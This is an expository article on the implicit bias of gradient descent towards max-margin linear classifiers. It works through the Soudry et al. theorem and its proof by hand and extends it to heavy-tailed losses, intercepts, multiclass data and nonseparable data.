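# The implicit bias of gradient descent in linear classification, and its use as a model for reinforcement learning

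## What does it mean for training to prefer one classifier over another?

Training prefers one classifier over another when its steps lead to that one, even though both fit the training data equally well and nothing in the objective favors either. This tendency is called the implicit bias of the training method. It is best understood for gradient descent, the standard procedure for training machine-learning models, when it is applied to linear classification, which sorts examples into two groups with a straight line or its higher-dimensional counterpart. In this case, mathematicians can work out exactly which solution gradient descent approaches. Researchers later applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and several courses of action can be equally good.

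### Separating lines and their margins

A linear classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes a score w·x by multiplying each number by the corresponding weight in a list w and adding up the products. It puts the input in class +1 if the score is positive and in class −1 if the score is negative. The training data consist of inputs x_n with labels y_n, each +1 or −1, and the classifier classifies example n correctly when y_n(w·x_n) > 0. From here on, x_n denotes the input already multiplied by its label, so this condition becomes w·x_n > 0. A negative example at (0, −1), for instance, becomes (0, 1). The data are linearly separable if some w satisfies the condition for every n.

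The inputs with score zero form the boundary between the classes. In two dimensions, it is a line through the origin, perpendicular to w. To allow boundaries that don't pass through the origin, practitioners usually append a constant 1 to every input. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that their theory then applies to the lengthened inputs, whose best separator is not quite the best one in the original space.

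The distance from example n to the boundary is w·x_n/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The margin of a separating classifier is the smallest of these distances. Making w ten times longer multiplies every score by ten but doesn't change the boundary or the margin.

Take three examples: positive ones at (2, 0) and (3, 3), and a negative one at (0, −1). After the change of sign they sit at (2, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 1), and their scores are 2w₁, 3w₁ + 3w₂ and w₂. Any w with two positive weights therefore classifies everything correctly, which covers a full quarter of all directions. The margins differ a good deal:

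| w | Score of (2, 0) | Score of (0, 1) | Score of (3, 3) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 9 | 0.45 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.71 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.89 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 12 | 0.63 |

The direction (1, 2) gives the largest margin, because turning the boundary either way brings it closer to one of the two nearest examples. Those two are the support vectors, the training examples that lie exactly at the maximum margin. The third example could move some distance or be removed without changing the best direction.

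The hard-margin support vector machine finds this direction by minimising ‖w‖² subject to w·x_n ≥ 1 for every n. This is equivalent to maximising the margin because we can rescale any separator so that its lowest score is 1 without changing its direction. Its margin is then 1/‖w‖, so the shortest such vector has the largest margin. In the example the solution is (½, 1), with scores 1, 1 and 4.5. Its length is about 1.12, so the maximum margin, written γ, is 1/1.12, or about 0.89.

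### A loss with no lowest point

Someone who trains a classifier by gradient descent usually chooses a loss ℓ(u) that shrinks as the score u grows, and minimises its total over the data, L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·x_n), instead of solving the support vector machine's problem. Two such losses are the exponential loss, exp(−u), and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−u)). They differ greatly for badly misclassified examples, but both shrink like exp(−u) for large positive scores, a property called an exponential tail. The logistic loss matters most in practice because its many-class version, cross-entropy, is the usual loss for neural network classifiers.

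Gradient descent starts from some w(0) and repeats the step

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)),

where the gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase and η is the step size. With the exponential loss, each step adds η Σ exp(−w·x_n) x_n to the weights. That is a mixture of the training examples in which the ones with the lowest scores count for most. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which w moves continuously with velocity −∇L(w).

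On separable data, this procedure never reaches a minimum. Lengthening any w that separates the data brings the loss closer to zero, but no finite w attains zero. In the example above, the exponential loss is 0.51 for w = (1, 1). Doubling w lowers it to 0.15 and tripling w lowers it to 0.05, though the boundary stays the same.

Soudry and colleagues give a short proof that gradient descent makes the length of w grow without limit, wherever training starts. Let w* be any vector that separates the data. Its dot product with the gradient at w is Σ ℓ′(w·x_n)(w*·x_n). Every ℓ′ is negative, because the loss decreases as the score rises, and every w*·x_n is positive, so neither the sum nor the gradient can be zero. But gradient descent on a smooth loss, with a small enough step, drives the gradient towards zero. This is possible only if every score w·x_n grows without limit, which requires the length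 of w to do the same.

Only the direction, w/‖w‖, can converge, and only the direction matters for classification. It is not obvious that it converges to any particular one. Once w separates the data, increasing its length is enough to drive the loss to zero, whichever separating direction it has. The objective alone therefore cannot determine the direction, so any rule that does must come from the path gradient descent takes.

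This question is much easier to answer for least squares, where the task is to match numbers instead of classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with one equation and two unknowns, w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. A line of solutions fits perfectly. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from the origin can only move along that direction, and it meets the line of solutions at (1/5, 2/5). This is the shortest solution, with length about 0.45. Others, such as (1, 0) and (0, ½), fit just as well but are longer.

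The same argument holds in general. Every gradient is a linear combination of the inputs, so weights that start at zero remain one. Any other perfect fit equals the one gradient descent reaches plus a vector perpendicular to all the inputs, so by Pythagoras it is longer. If the weights start elsewhere, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit nearest to the starting point. Zhao also shows that adding an explicit penalty on ‖w‖² gives the same shortest solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

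None of this carries over directly to the logistic loss. When there is no finite solution, there is no shortest solution, nor one nearest the starting point.

### Why the question mattered in 2017

Classical learning theory attributes good performance on new data to limits on the set of models a method can return. If the set is small enough, a model that does well on the training data will probably do well on new data too. By that reasoning, a network with far more parameters than examples should perform poorly on new data unless something limits the models it can learn. The usual limit is explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

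Experiments kept contradicting this. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks of increasing size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with no explicit regularisation. A hidden layer of 32 units was enough to bring the training error to zero, but the test error kept falling as they added more. They suggested that the optimiser was biased towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps of small norm (length), since most of the ways a large network could fit the training data perfectly would predict new data terribly. They treated the cross-entropy loss's lack of a minimum as a nuisance, and altered the far tail of the loss so that it reached zero and they could say that training had found a minimum.

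Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the difficulty harder to avoid in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained an image-recognition network with about 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, first with the true labels and then with random ones. The network fitted both sets of labels perfectly. With random labels, its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among the ten classes. With true labels, its test accuracy was 85.8% without data augmentation or a weight penalty, and 89.1% with both.

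The random-label result rules out any explanation based only on what the network can represent, since that was identical in the two runs. The second comparison shows that the explicit regularisers helped by only a few points, so they were not the main explanation. That left the data, the architecture and the training procedure. Linear models were a setting where researchers could hope to prove results about the training procedure.

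A small norm does not fully explain why a classifier does well on new data. Zhang and colleagues tested the minimum-norm idea on MNIST, using a linear method that fits the labels exactly. Preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. If norm alone explained performance, the error should have risen too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that accounts of deep learning which appeal to the low norm or "simplicity" of the fitted model still lack a theorem connecting that property to success on new data. The 2017 work established which solution training selects, but not that this solution is a good one.

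### Two earlier near-answers

Statisticians had already encountered this puzzle in boosting. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, combines many crude classifiers, such as decision trees, by weighted vote. The combined classifier is linear in their votes, and its weights are the voting weights. Each round of AdaBoost changes one weight to reduce the exponential loss.

In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost on a letter-recognition dataset. Training error reached zero after five trees, but test error kept falling, from 8.4% with five trees to 3.1% with a thousand. They attributed this to the margins, which were still growing. With five trees, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and with a hundred, none did. They also proved an upper bound on test error that decreases as the margins grow, but conceded that it was too loose for quantitative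 predictions.

The margin in boosting is the L1 margin, which is the lowest score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The ordinary margin divides by the Euclidean length of w instead. The two margins can favor different classifiers. For a single example at (2, 1), the ordinary margin is largest when w points along (2, 1), while the L1 margin is largest when w = (1, 0), which gives the second input no weight.

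AdaBoost does not always reach the largest L1 margin. Schapire and colleagues had proved that it reaches at least half of that margin, but whether it always reaches the maximum stayed open for years. *The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire, 2004) showed that it can fall short, and *Analysis of Boosting Algorithms Using the Smooth Margin Function* (Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies, 2007) established how far. By the formula in the 2007 paper, AdaBoost can end up with a margin close to 0.26 when the best possible margin is 0.5.

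Boosting can fall short of the maximum margin because its steps are too large. *Boosting with early stopping* proves that the margin approaches the maximum as the step size goes to zero. In *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, Telgarsky (2013) showed that multiplying the usual steps by a small constant is enough, for the logistic loss as well as the exponential. The smaller the constant, the closer the margin comes to its maximum. This was already an implicit bias, since the exponential loss has no explicit term for maximizing the margin. But boosting changes one weight at a time, whereas gradient descent changes all of them at once, so these results did not establish the bias of gradient descent.

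The second precursor concerned the loss rather than the algorithm. In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) added a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, which makes the best w finite, and studied its direction as λ shrinks to zero. These solutions form the regularisation path. They proved that on separable data the path's direction converges to the max-margin direction, for any loss that falls quickly enough. With an L1 penalty, it converges to an L1 max-margin direction, and in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (2004) they showed that boosting approximately follows the L1 path.

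The proof compares weight vectors of equal length that point in different directions. In the three-example problem, a w of length 1 has a lower exponential loss along (1, 1) than along the max-margin direction (1, 2), 0.75 compared with 0.84. At length 10, the loss along (1, 1) is about three times as large as the loss along (1, 2), and at length 50 it is more than five thousand times as large. As the penalty weakens, the best w grows longer and the lowest score determines almost all of the loss, so a direction with a smaller margin cannot remain the best. "Quickly enough" means that as two different scores are scaled up together, the ratio of the loss at the lower score to the loss at the higher one grows without limit. The exponential and logistic losses meet this condition, but a loss such as 1/u does not, because the ratio stays constant.

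The theorem describes the best solution at each penalty strength, but an optimiser running without a penalty need not visit any of those solutions. The two can end at different separators with the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once a score reaches 1. This loss satisfies the condition of Rosset and colleagues, so its regularisation path ends at the max-margin separator. But as Telgarsky points out, minimising it without a penalty can stop at any point of zero error, including one with a poor margin. For losses that never reach zero, the regularisation path and unpenalised gradient descent converge to the same direction if either converges to one. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) gave the general proof. Soudry and colleagues had already proved that, for the logistic and exponential losses, plain gradient descent without a penalty approaches the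 max-margin direction from any starting point.

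## Which separating line does gradient descent choose, and why?

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction because the loss has an exponential tail. Each example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so late in training almost all of the change in the weights comes from the examples nearest the boundary. Soudry and colleagues proved a theorem that makes this precise and gives a formula for the weights after t steps. A case with two training examples shows where the formula comes from.

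### Two points worked by hand

Suppose the data consist of a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (−1, 1). Changing the sign of the negative example gives (1, −1), so the two scores are w₁ + 2w₂ and w₁ − w₂. The support vector machine's solution is ŵ = (1, 0), which gives both examples a score of 1, so both are support vectors and the maximum margin is 1. This solution is a weighted sum of the two examples, ⅓(1, 2) + ⅔(1, −1). The coefficients ⅓ and ⅔ are the dual weights, which appear again in the proof.

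Now train by gradient flow with the exponential loss, starting from w = (0, 0). Both scores are zero, so both examples count equally, and the weights set off in the direction (1, 2) + (1, −1) = (2, 1). That is 26.6 degrees away from ŵ. From then on the two weights move according to

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) (e^(−2w₂) + e^(w₂))

dw₂/dt = e^(−w₁) (2e^(−2w₂) − e^(w₂)).

The bracket in the second equation is zero when e^(3w₂) = 2, which gives w₂ = (ln 2)/3, or about 0.231. It is positive below that value and negative above it, so w₂ rises to 0.231 and stays there. At that value, the example (1, −1) has exactly twice as much weight in the gradient as (1, 2). The two balance because, per unit of weight, (1, 2) pushes w₂ up twice as much as (1, −1) pushes it down.

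Once w₂ has settled, the first equation becomes dw₁/dt ≈ 1.89e^(−w₁). This means that e^(w₁) grows at a constant rate of 1.89, so w₁ is about ln(1.89t), or ln t + 0.637. Together,

w(t) ≈ (ln t + 0.637, 0.231).

The first weight grows forever and the second stops, so the direction turns towards (1, 0):

| Time t | w(t), from the formula | Loss | Angle from ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.94, 0.23) | 0.1 | 4.5° |
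| 1,000 | (7.54, 0.23) | 0.001 | 1.8° |
| 1,000,000 | (14.45, 0.23) | 0.000001 | 0.9° |

The loss shrinks roughly like 1/t, while the angle shrinks only like 1/ln t. Zhao describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

### The theorem

For any number of examples in any number of dimensions, the weights are still the sum of a term that grows logarithmically along ŵ and a remainder that matters less and less. Soudry and colleagues prove this under three assumptions.

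First, the data are linearly separable.

Second, the loss ℓ(u) is positive, smooth, and strictly decreasing to zero as the score u grows. Smooth means that the slope ℓ′ changes by at most M times the change in the score, for some constant M. The slope must also not approach zero as the score becomes very negative, because gradient descent could then stall on a badly misclassified example.

Third, the slope has an exponential tail, meaning that for some positive constants a and b, −ℓ′(u) lies between (1 − e^(−au))e^(−u) and (1 + e^(−bu))e^(−u) for all large enough u. The logistic loss meets this condition because its −ℓ′(u) equals e^(−u)/(1 + e^(−u)), which is less than e^(−u) and more than (1 − e^(−u))e^(−u). A tail like 3e^(−2u) also works, since rescaling the inputs and the step size gives the standard form. The loss does not have to be convex.

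The step size must satisfy η < 2/(Mσ²), where σ² is the largest value that Σ(v·x_n)² can take for a vector v of length 1. The product Mσ² limits how sharply the total loss can curve, so the condition rules out steps that overshoot badly. For the logistic loss, M is ¼, and for the two points above, σ² is about 5.3, so any step size below about 1.5 works. The exponential loss has no finite M, because its slope steepens without limit as scores become more negative. For the exponential loss, a step size below 1/L(w(0)) works, and this bound is ½ for the two points when w(0) = 0.

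Under these conditions, from any starting point,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. For the others it grows at most as fast as log log t. In both cases it becomes negligible next to log t, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖, the max-margin direction.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so inputs drawn from a continuous distribution will produce one with probability zero (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*). The exceptions are datasets with a support vector whose dual weight is zero, which means that the example lies exactly at the maximum margin but contributes nothing to ŵ.

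The points (1, 0) and (1, 1) are a simple case. Here ŵ is again (1, 0) and both examples score 1, but ŵ equals the first example, with no contribution from the second. Under gradient flow, w₁ grows roughly like ln t, as before. The second weight obeys dw₂/dt = e^(−w₁)e^(−w₂), which is roughly e^(−w₂)/t, so e^(w₂) grows like ln t and w₂ like ln ln t. w₂ never stops growing, because the second example pushes it up and the first has no effect on it. The direction still converges to (1, 0), but a little more slowly. Moving the second point slightly to the left or right removes the degeneracy. Inputs drawn from a continuous distribution would never line up this exactly, though inputs with whole-number features can.

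The first published version of the theorem left these cases out. Soudry and colleagues included them in the 2018 journal version, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky independently proved convergence for them in work that also covers data that no line can separate. Some later papers still exclude them for convenience. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025), which studies training on several tasks in sequence, assumes that every support vector has a positive dual weight.

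### The proof

The previous section showed that if the gradient tends to zero, every score must grow without limit, and so must the length of w. The step-size condition, η < 2/(Mσ²), ensures that the gradient does tend to zero. On a smooth loss, each step lowers L by at least η(1 − Mσ²η/2)‖∇L‖², and the factor in front of ‖∇L‖² is positive exactly when the condition holds. Since the loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, the squared gradient lengths must have a finite sum, so they must tend to zero.

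Next, suppose for the moment that the direction of w converges to some limit w∞. Then w(t) = g(t)w∞ + ρ(t), where g(t) grows without limit and ρ(t) is small by comparison. With the exponential loss, example n enters the gradient with weight

exp(−g(t) w∞·x_n) · exp(−ρ(t)·x_n).

As g(t) grows, the first factor dominates, and eventually only the examples tied for the lowest score under w∞ matter, even if others score only slightly higher. In the previous section's three-example problem, the support vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) score 1 under ŵ, and (3, 3) scores 4.5. The weights of the support vectors therefore fall like 1/t, while that of (3, 3) falls like 1/t^4.5. By t = 10, the weight of (3, 3) is less than a thousandth of either support vector's.

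The weight vector is its starting value plus the sum of all the steps so far. Since its length grows without limit, the starting value and the early steps become negligible, and what remains is a sum of the lowest-scoring examples with non-negative coefficients. So w∞ is such a sum too. Rescale it so that the lowest score is exactly 1, and call the result w. It then has three properties:

- every score w·x_n is at least 1;
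- w = Σ α_n x_n, with every α_n at least zero;
- α_n = 0 for every example whose score is above 1.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for whether a point solves a constrained optimisation problem, written out for the support vector machine. A vector that meets them must be the shortest with all scores at least 1. To see why, let v be any other vector whose scores are all at least 1. Then

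v·w = Σ α_n (v·x_n) ≥ Σ α_n = Σ α_n (w·x_n) = ‖w‖².

The second equality holds because α_n is zero wherever w·x_n differs from 1. A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so ‖v‖‖w‖ ≥ ‖w‖². Therefore v is at least as long as w, and so w = ŵ.

This argument identifies the limit, but it presupposes that there is one, and it does not determine g(t). To fill both gaps, Soudry and colleagues start from a guess for the whole path and then show that training stays close to it. The guess is

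w(t) = ŵ log t + w̃,

where w̃ is a fixed offset. It is easiest to check for gradient flow with the exponential loss. Along the guessed path the weights move with velocity ŵ/t. The score of each support vector is log t + w̃·x_n, so it enters the gradient with weight exp(−w̃·x_n)/t. The support vectors' part of the gradient therefore matches the velocity ŵ/t exactly if

exp(−w̃·x_n) = α_n for every support vector,

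because then their weighted sum is (1/t) Σ α_n x_n = ŵ/t. This is also why the growth has to be logarithmic. If the weights grew like 2 log t, the gradient would shrink like 1/t², too fast to keep them moving at a speed proportional to 1/t. If they grew like ½ log t, it would shrink like 1/√t and drive them faster than that.

For the two points, the condition gives w̃₁ + 2w̃₂ = ln 3 and w̃₁ − w̃₂ = ln 1.5. The solution is (0.637, 0.231), the same offset as before. In general, each support vector gives one equation. Almost all datasets in d dimensions have at most d support vectors, which are linearly independent and have positive dual weights, so a solution exists. If some dual weight α_n is zero, the equations have no solution because an exponential is never zero, so the degenerate datasets need a separate argument.

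It remains to bound the error r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃. Write z_n for r(t)·x_n, the amount by which example n's score differs from the guess. Then ½‖r‖² changes at the rate

(1/t) Σ α_n (e^(−z_n) − 1) z_n + Σ exp(−w(t)·x_n) z_n,

where the first sum runs over the support vectors and the second over all other examples. No term of the first sum is positive, since e^(−z) − 1 is negative when z is positive and positive when z is negative. In other words, a support vector whose score is ahead of the guess has less influence than the guess requires, and one whose score is behind has more, so errors in these scores tend to correct themselves.

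The second sum can increase the error, but only by a finite amount over the whole of training. Each remaining example scores at least some θ > 1 under ŵ, and ze^(−z) is never more than 1, so each term is at most a constant times t^(−θ). The integral of t^(−θ) from t = 1 to infinity is finite because θ > 1. The error is therefore bounded, and so is ρ(t) = w̃ + r(t).

The full proof also covers steps of finite size and losses that are only approximately exponential. Both add terms, and Soudry and colleagues show that the sums of these terms are finite too. They also prove that r(t) shrinks to zero when the support vectors span the data, meaning that every other example is a linear combination of them. The formula with the offset is then exact in the limit, as it is for the two points.

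### What the limit does not depend on

Unlike in least squares, the starting point has no effect on the final direction. In the two-point example, w₂ converges to 0.231 from any initial value. With fewer examples, the starting point can permanently affect the weights, but not their final direction. If the only example is (1, 0), gradient descent never changes w₂, so a run that starts at (0, 5) still has w₂ = 5 after a million steps. The angle between w and (1, 0) still tends to zero because w₁ grows without bound.

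The step size affects only the offset. With steps of size η, the condition on w̃ becomes η exp(−w̃·x_n) = α_n, which adds ŵ log η to the offset. This is equivalent to replacing t with ηt, so larger steps follow the same path in fewer iterations.

With the logistic loss, the steps don't need to be small. Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, studied steps so large that the loss sometimes rises from one step to the next. They proved that with any constant step size, the weights still grow without limit along the max-margin direction, and their component perpendicular to it converges to the minimizer of a strongly convex function. In the two-point example, that function is e^(−2w₂) + e^(w₂), which is lowest at w₂ = 0.231. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, but with the exponential loss a single badly misclassified example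 can produce an enormous gradient, so large steps can make training diverge catastrophically.

Outside that extreme, gradient descent converges to the same separating line with either loss, because on separable data it eventually classifies every example correctly, and from then on only the tail of the loss matters.

The number of examples on each side doesn't affect the limit either, but its effect on the weights can last beyond any practical stopping time. Suppose the training data contain a thousand copies of (1, 2) and one of (1, −1). The max-margin direction is still (1, 0), so the theorem guarantees the same limit. But the second equation now balances when 2,000e^(−2w₂) = e^(w₂), so w₂ settles at 2.53 instead of 0.231. The weights are still about 14 degrees from ŵ at t = 1,000, compared with 1.8 degrees before, and about 9 degrees from it at t = 1,000,000.

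The proof relies on every step being a multiple of the gradient, so its conclusion may not hold for other update rules. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reports that the limit of Adam, a popular optimiser, depends on whether its update formula includes a small stabilising constant.

### Losses with heavier tails

Changing the tail of the loss can change the limit direction. If the loss equals 1/u for large scores u, an example with score u enters the gradient with weight 1/u². A direction can be the limit only if the gradient step along it points the same way. At (1, 0) both examples have the same score and therefore the same weight, so the gradient step points along (2, 1) and (1, 0) cannot be the limit. The direction that satisfies the condition is about (1, 0.096), which is 5.5 degrees from (1, 0) and has a margin of 0.90 instead of 1.

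The exponential loss avoids this because the relative weight of two examples depends on the difference between their scores. To make (1, −1) count twice as much as (1, 2), their scores need to differ by ln 2, and the tilt needed to produce that difference shrinks as the classifier's weights grow. With 1/u, the relative weight depends on the ratio of the scores, so keeping the examples unequally weighted requires a fixed ratio, which only a permanent tilt can maintain. Nacson and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of support vectors, noting that under a polynomial tail the contribution of the other examples never becomes negligible.

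A tilt of 5.5 degrees is small, but the loss of margin can be much more serious. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* constructs a dataset with many copies of (0.1, 0.1) and a single example at (0.6, −0.8). The maximum margin is about 0.136 however many copies there are. For a loss with tail u^(−b), the margin at the limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(b+1)), where n is the number of examples. With the 1/u loss and ten thousand copies, it is about 0.01. The copies permanently outweigh the single example, whereas under an exponential tail their influence on the direction would fade.

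The same paper proves that if the inputs have length at most 1 and the loss is convex and decreases strictly to zero, any limiting direction has a margin of at least γ²/(2n), so it still separates the data. However, there may be no limiting direction. The paper constructs a smooth, convex loss that alternates forever between stretches of exp(−u) and 1/u. Each stretch is long enough to pull the best direction towards the limit for that form of the loss, so the direction keeps swinging between the two limits.

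The max-margin result does not require an exactly exponential tail. Nacson and colleagues extend it to losses whose slope falls faster than every power of u, under some technical conditions. Their general proof assumes that the weights and the gradient each converge in direction, an assumption Soudry and colleagues did not need. For slopes of the form exp(−u^ν), they can drop that assumption when ν is above ¼, which covers tails as heavy as exp(−√u). The dividing line therefore lies roughly between losses that fall faster than any power and those that fall like a power. Practitioners use the logistic loss and cross-entropy, which have exponential tails, but *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* says that the difference in margins does not fully explain why people avoid polynomial tails.

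### The intercept changes which margin is largest

If a constant 1 is appended to each input, its weight b acts as an intercept, and the score becomes w·x + b. Soudry and colleagues point out that gradient descent then approaches the vector that minimises ‖w‖² + b² among those that give every example a score of at least 1 after the change of sign. A standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone and leaves b free.

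One input dimension is enough to show the difference. With a positive example at 5 and a negative one at −1, the standard support vector machine places the boundary halfway between them, at 2. Appending the constant and changing the sign of the negative example gives (5, 1) and (1, −1). The shortest vector (w, b) that gives both a score of at least 1 is (½, −½), with scores of 2 and 1. Its boundary is where ½x − ½ = 0, at x = 1. Moving the boundary to 2 would make w smaller but b larger in size, and b² would increase by more than w² would decrease.

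The size of the appended constant is arbitrary, but it affects where the boundary ends up. With a constant of ½, the boundary would end up at 0.25. With a constant of 2, a large intercept adds so little to the norm that the boundary ends up at 2, where the standard support vector machine puts it. Giving the intercept its own learning rate has the same effect as changing the constant, and quadrupling that rate corresponds to doubling the constant. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) analyses the case of several classes and shows that gradient descent with separate rates for the weights and intercepts still converges to a max-margin solution, for a margin that depends on the two rates. The relative learning rates can therefore affect which classifier counts as having the largest margin, although the overall step size does not.

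### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector w_k per class and assigns an input x to the class with the highest score w_k·x. To compute the cross-entropy loss, we exponentiate the K scores, divide each exponential by the sum of all K to get probabilities, and take minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, this reduces to the logistic loss applied to the correct class's score minus the other class's score.

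Soudry and colleagues state a corresponding theorem for this case. For almost all separable datasets and any small enough step size,

w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + ρ_k(t),

with bounded remainders. The vectors ŵ_k solve the K-class support vector machine, which minimises Σ‖w_k‖² while requiring the correct class of every example to outscore each of the other classes by at least 1. Each pair of an example and a wrong class now plays the part that a single example played before, and the support vectors are the pairs in which the correct class leads by exactly 1.

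For some years this result was limited to cross-entropy, because it was unclear what an exponential tail should mean for a loss that depends on several scores at once. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (Ravi, Scott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition for losses that treat all classes alike and depend only on the leads u₁, …, u_(K−1) of the correct class over the others. Cross-entropy, for instance, equals log(1 + Σ exp(−u_i)). The definition requires that, once all the leads are large, the slope of the loss with respect to each u_i is close to −exp(−u_i), up to a constant factor. The size of the slope must be between (1 − Σ exp(−u_j)) exp(−u_i) and exp(−u_i), up to the same constant factor.

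Besides cross-entropy, this covers the multiclass exponential loss, Σ exp(−u_i), and PairLogLoss, Σ log(1 + exp(−u_i)), which applies the logistic loss to each lead separately. Ravi and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the same K-class support vector machine solution for convex losses of this kind. Their proof closely follows the binary one. It subtracts ŵ log t and a fixed offset from the weights and shows that the remainder stays bounded. Unlike the binary theorem, their result requires the loss to be convex.

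The proofs of both multiclass theorems also need an offset w̃ that gives every support vector the right weight in the gradient. For two classes, Soudry and colleagues proved that one exists for almost all datasets, using the fact that the support vectors are then linearly independent. Ravi and colleagues note that the earlier paper assumed this without proof for more than two classes, and their own theorem does the same. The two-class argument does not carry over directly, because one input can appear in several support pairs, once for each wrong class, so the vectors involved are no longer independent draws. Ravi and colleagues conjecture that the offset still exists for almost all datasets. They tested this on 100 random separable datasets for each combination of two to six dimensions and three to six classes, 2,000 in all, and the offset existed every time.

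## What does gradient descent do when the data cannot be fully separated?

When no line separates the data completely, the weights under gradient descent can settle at finite values in some directions while growing forever in others, as they do on separable data. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, proved that the data alone determine in which directions the weights settle and in which they grow, and that gradient descent approaches a single ray. The paper appeared at a conference in 2019 as *The implicit bias of gradient descent on nonseparable data*.

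In a spam filter trained by gradient descent, some weights can keep growing while others settle. Suppose the filter's inputs record which words an email contains, and one word occurs only in spam. Raising that word's weight improves the score of every training email that contains it and doesn't change the scores of the others, so the loss keeps falling and the weight keeps growing. If no choice of weights on the other words separates the remaining emails into spam and non-spam, those weights settle.

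### Splitting the data

From here on n is the number of examples and x_i is the i-th input, already multiplied by its label. The split tests the examples one at a time. Example i belongs to the separable part if some vector u gives it a positive score and gives no example in the whole dataset a negative one:

u·x_i > 0, and u·x_j ≥ 0 for every j.

All other examples form the remainder. Each test uses the full dataset, so the order of testing doesn't matter and the split is unique.

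A different u may pass the test for each separable example, but the sum of these vectors passes it for all of them. The sum also gives every example in the remainder a score of zero, since a positive score would have put that example in the separable part. Moving the weights in the direction of this sum therefore improves the fit to the separable part without changing the fit to the remainder.

Let S be the subspace spanned by the examples in the remainder. Every nonzero v in S gives at least one of these examples a negative score. Suppose instead that some v gave none of them a negative score. Their scores could not all be zero, because v is a nonzero vector in the span of these examples, so at least one would be positive. This v might misclassify some separable examples, but adding a large multiple of the sum from the previous paragraph would correct them without changing any score in the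 remainder. The resulting vector would give an example in the remainder a positive score and no example a negative score, so that example would have passed the test and would not be in the remainder. Therefore, if the weights move far enough in any direction within S, some example's loss grows without limit. The remainder therefore has a best fit at a finite point v̄ in S, which is unique because the logistic loss is strictly convex.

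The direction of growth is the max-margin direction of the separable examples after removing each example's component in S. We write ū for the unit vector in this direction and γ for its margin on these projected examples. The ray is v̄ + rū for r ≥ 0.

The "separable part" is the largest set of examples that a linear classifier can get right without getting any other example wrong. It can be much smaller than the largest set that a linear classifier can get right. If the separable part is the whole dataset, S contains only the origin, v̄ is zero, and the result reduces to the separable case. If it is empty, the loss has a minimum at finite weights and gradient descent converges to it. Ji and Telgarsky illustrate a case in between with two discs of points, one per class, that touch at the origin. The point at the origin scores zero whatever the weights are, so it forms the remainder and all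 the other points form the separable part. The loss can never fall below the contribution of the point at the origin.

Telgarsky had already divided examples this way in *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (2011), which calls the remainder the hard core. The later paper added the subspace S and the direction ū, which describe the path of the weights.

### Four examples worked by hand

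Suppose the input (0, 1) appears three times, twice labelled positive and once negative, and the input (0.6, 0.8) appears once, labelled positive. After the change of sign, the examples are (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.6, 0.8).

Any vector that gives (0, 1) a positive score gives (0, −1) a negative score, and vice versa, so all three of these examples fail the test. The fourth example, (0.6, 0.8), passes because the vector (1, 0) gives it a score of 0.6 and gives the other three a score of zero. The separable part therefore contains only the fourth example, even though w = (0, 1) would classify three of the four correctly.

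S is the vertical axis. On this axis, the total logistic loss of the remainder is 2 log(1 + e^(−w₂)) + log(1 + e^(w₂)), which is lowest when e^(w₂) = 2. So v̄ = (0, ln 2), or about (0, 0.693). There the model gives the input (0, 1) a probability of 2/3 of being positive, which matches the fraction of its labels that are positive. Removing the vertical component of (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.6, 0), so ū = (1, 0) and γ = 0.6. The ray is horizontal and consists of the points (r, ln 2).

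Under gradient flow on the total loss, w₂ settles near ln 2, and w₁ then grows at a rate of about 0.345e^(−0.6w₁). This gives

w(t) ≈ ((ln t − 1.58)/0.6, 0.693).

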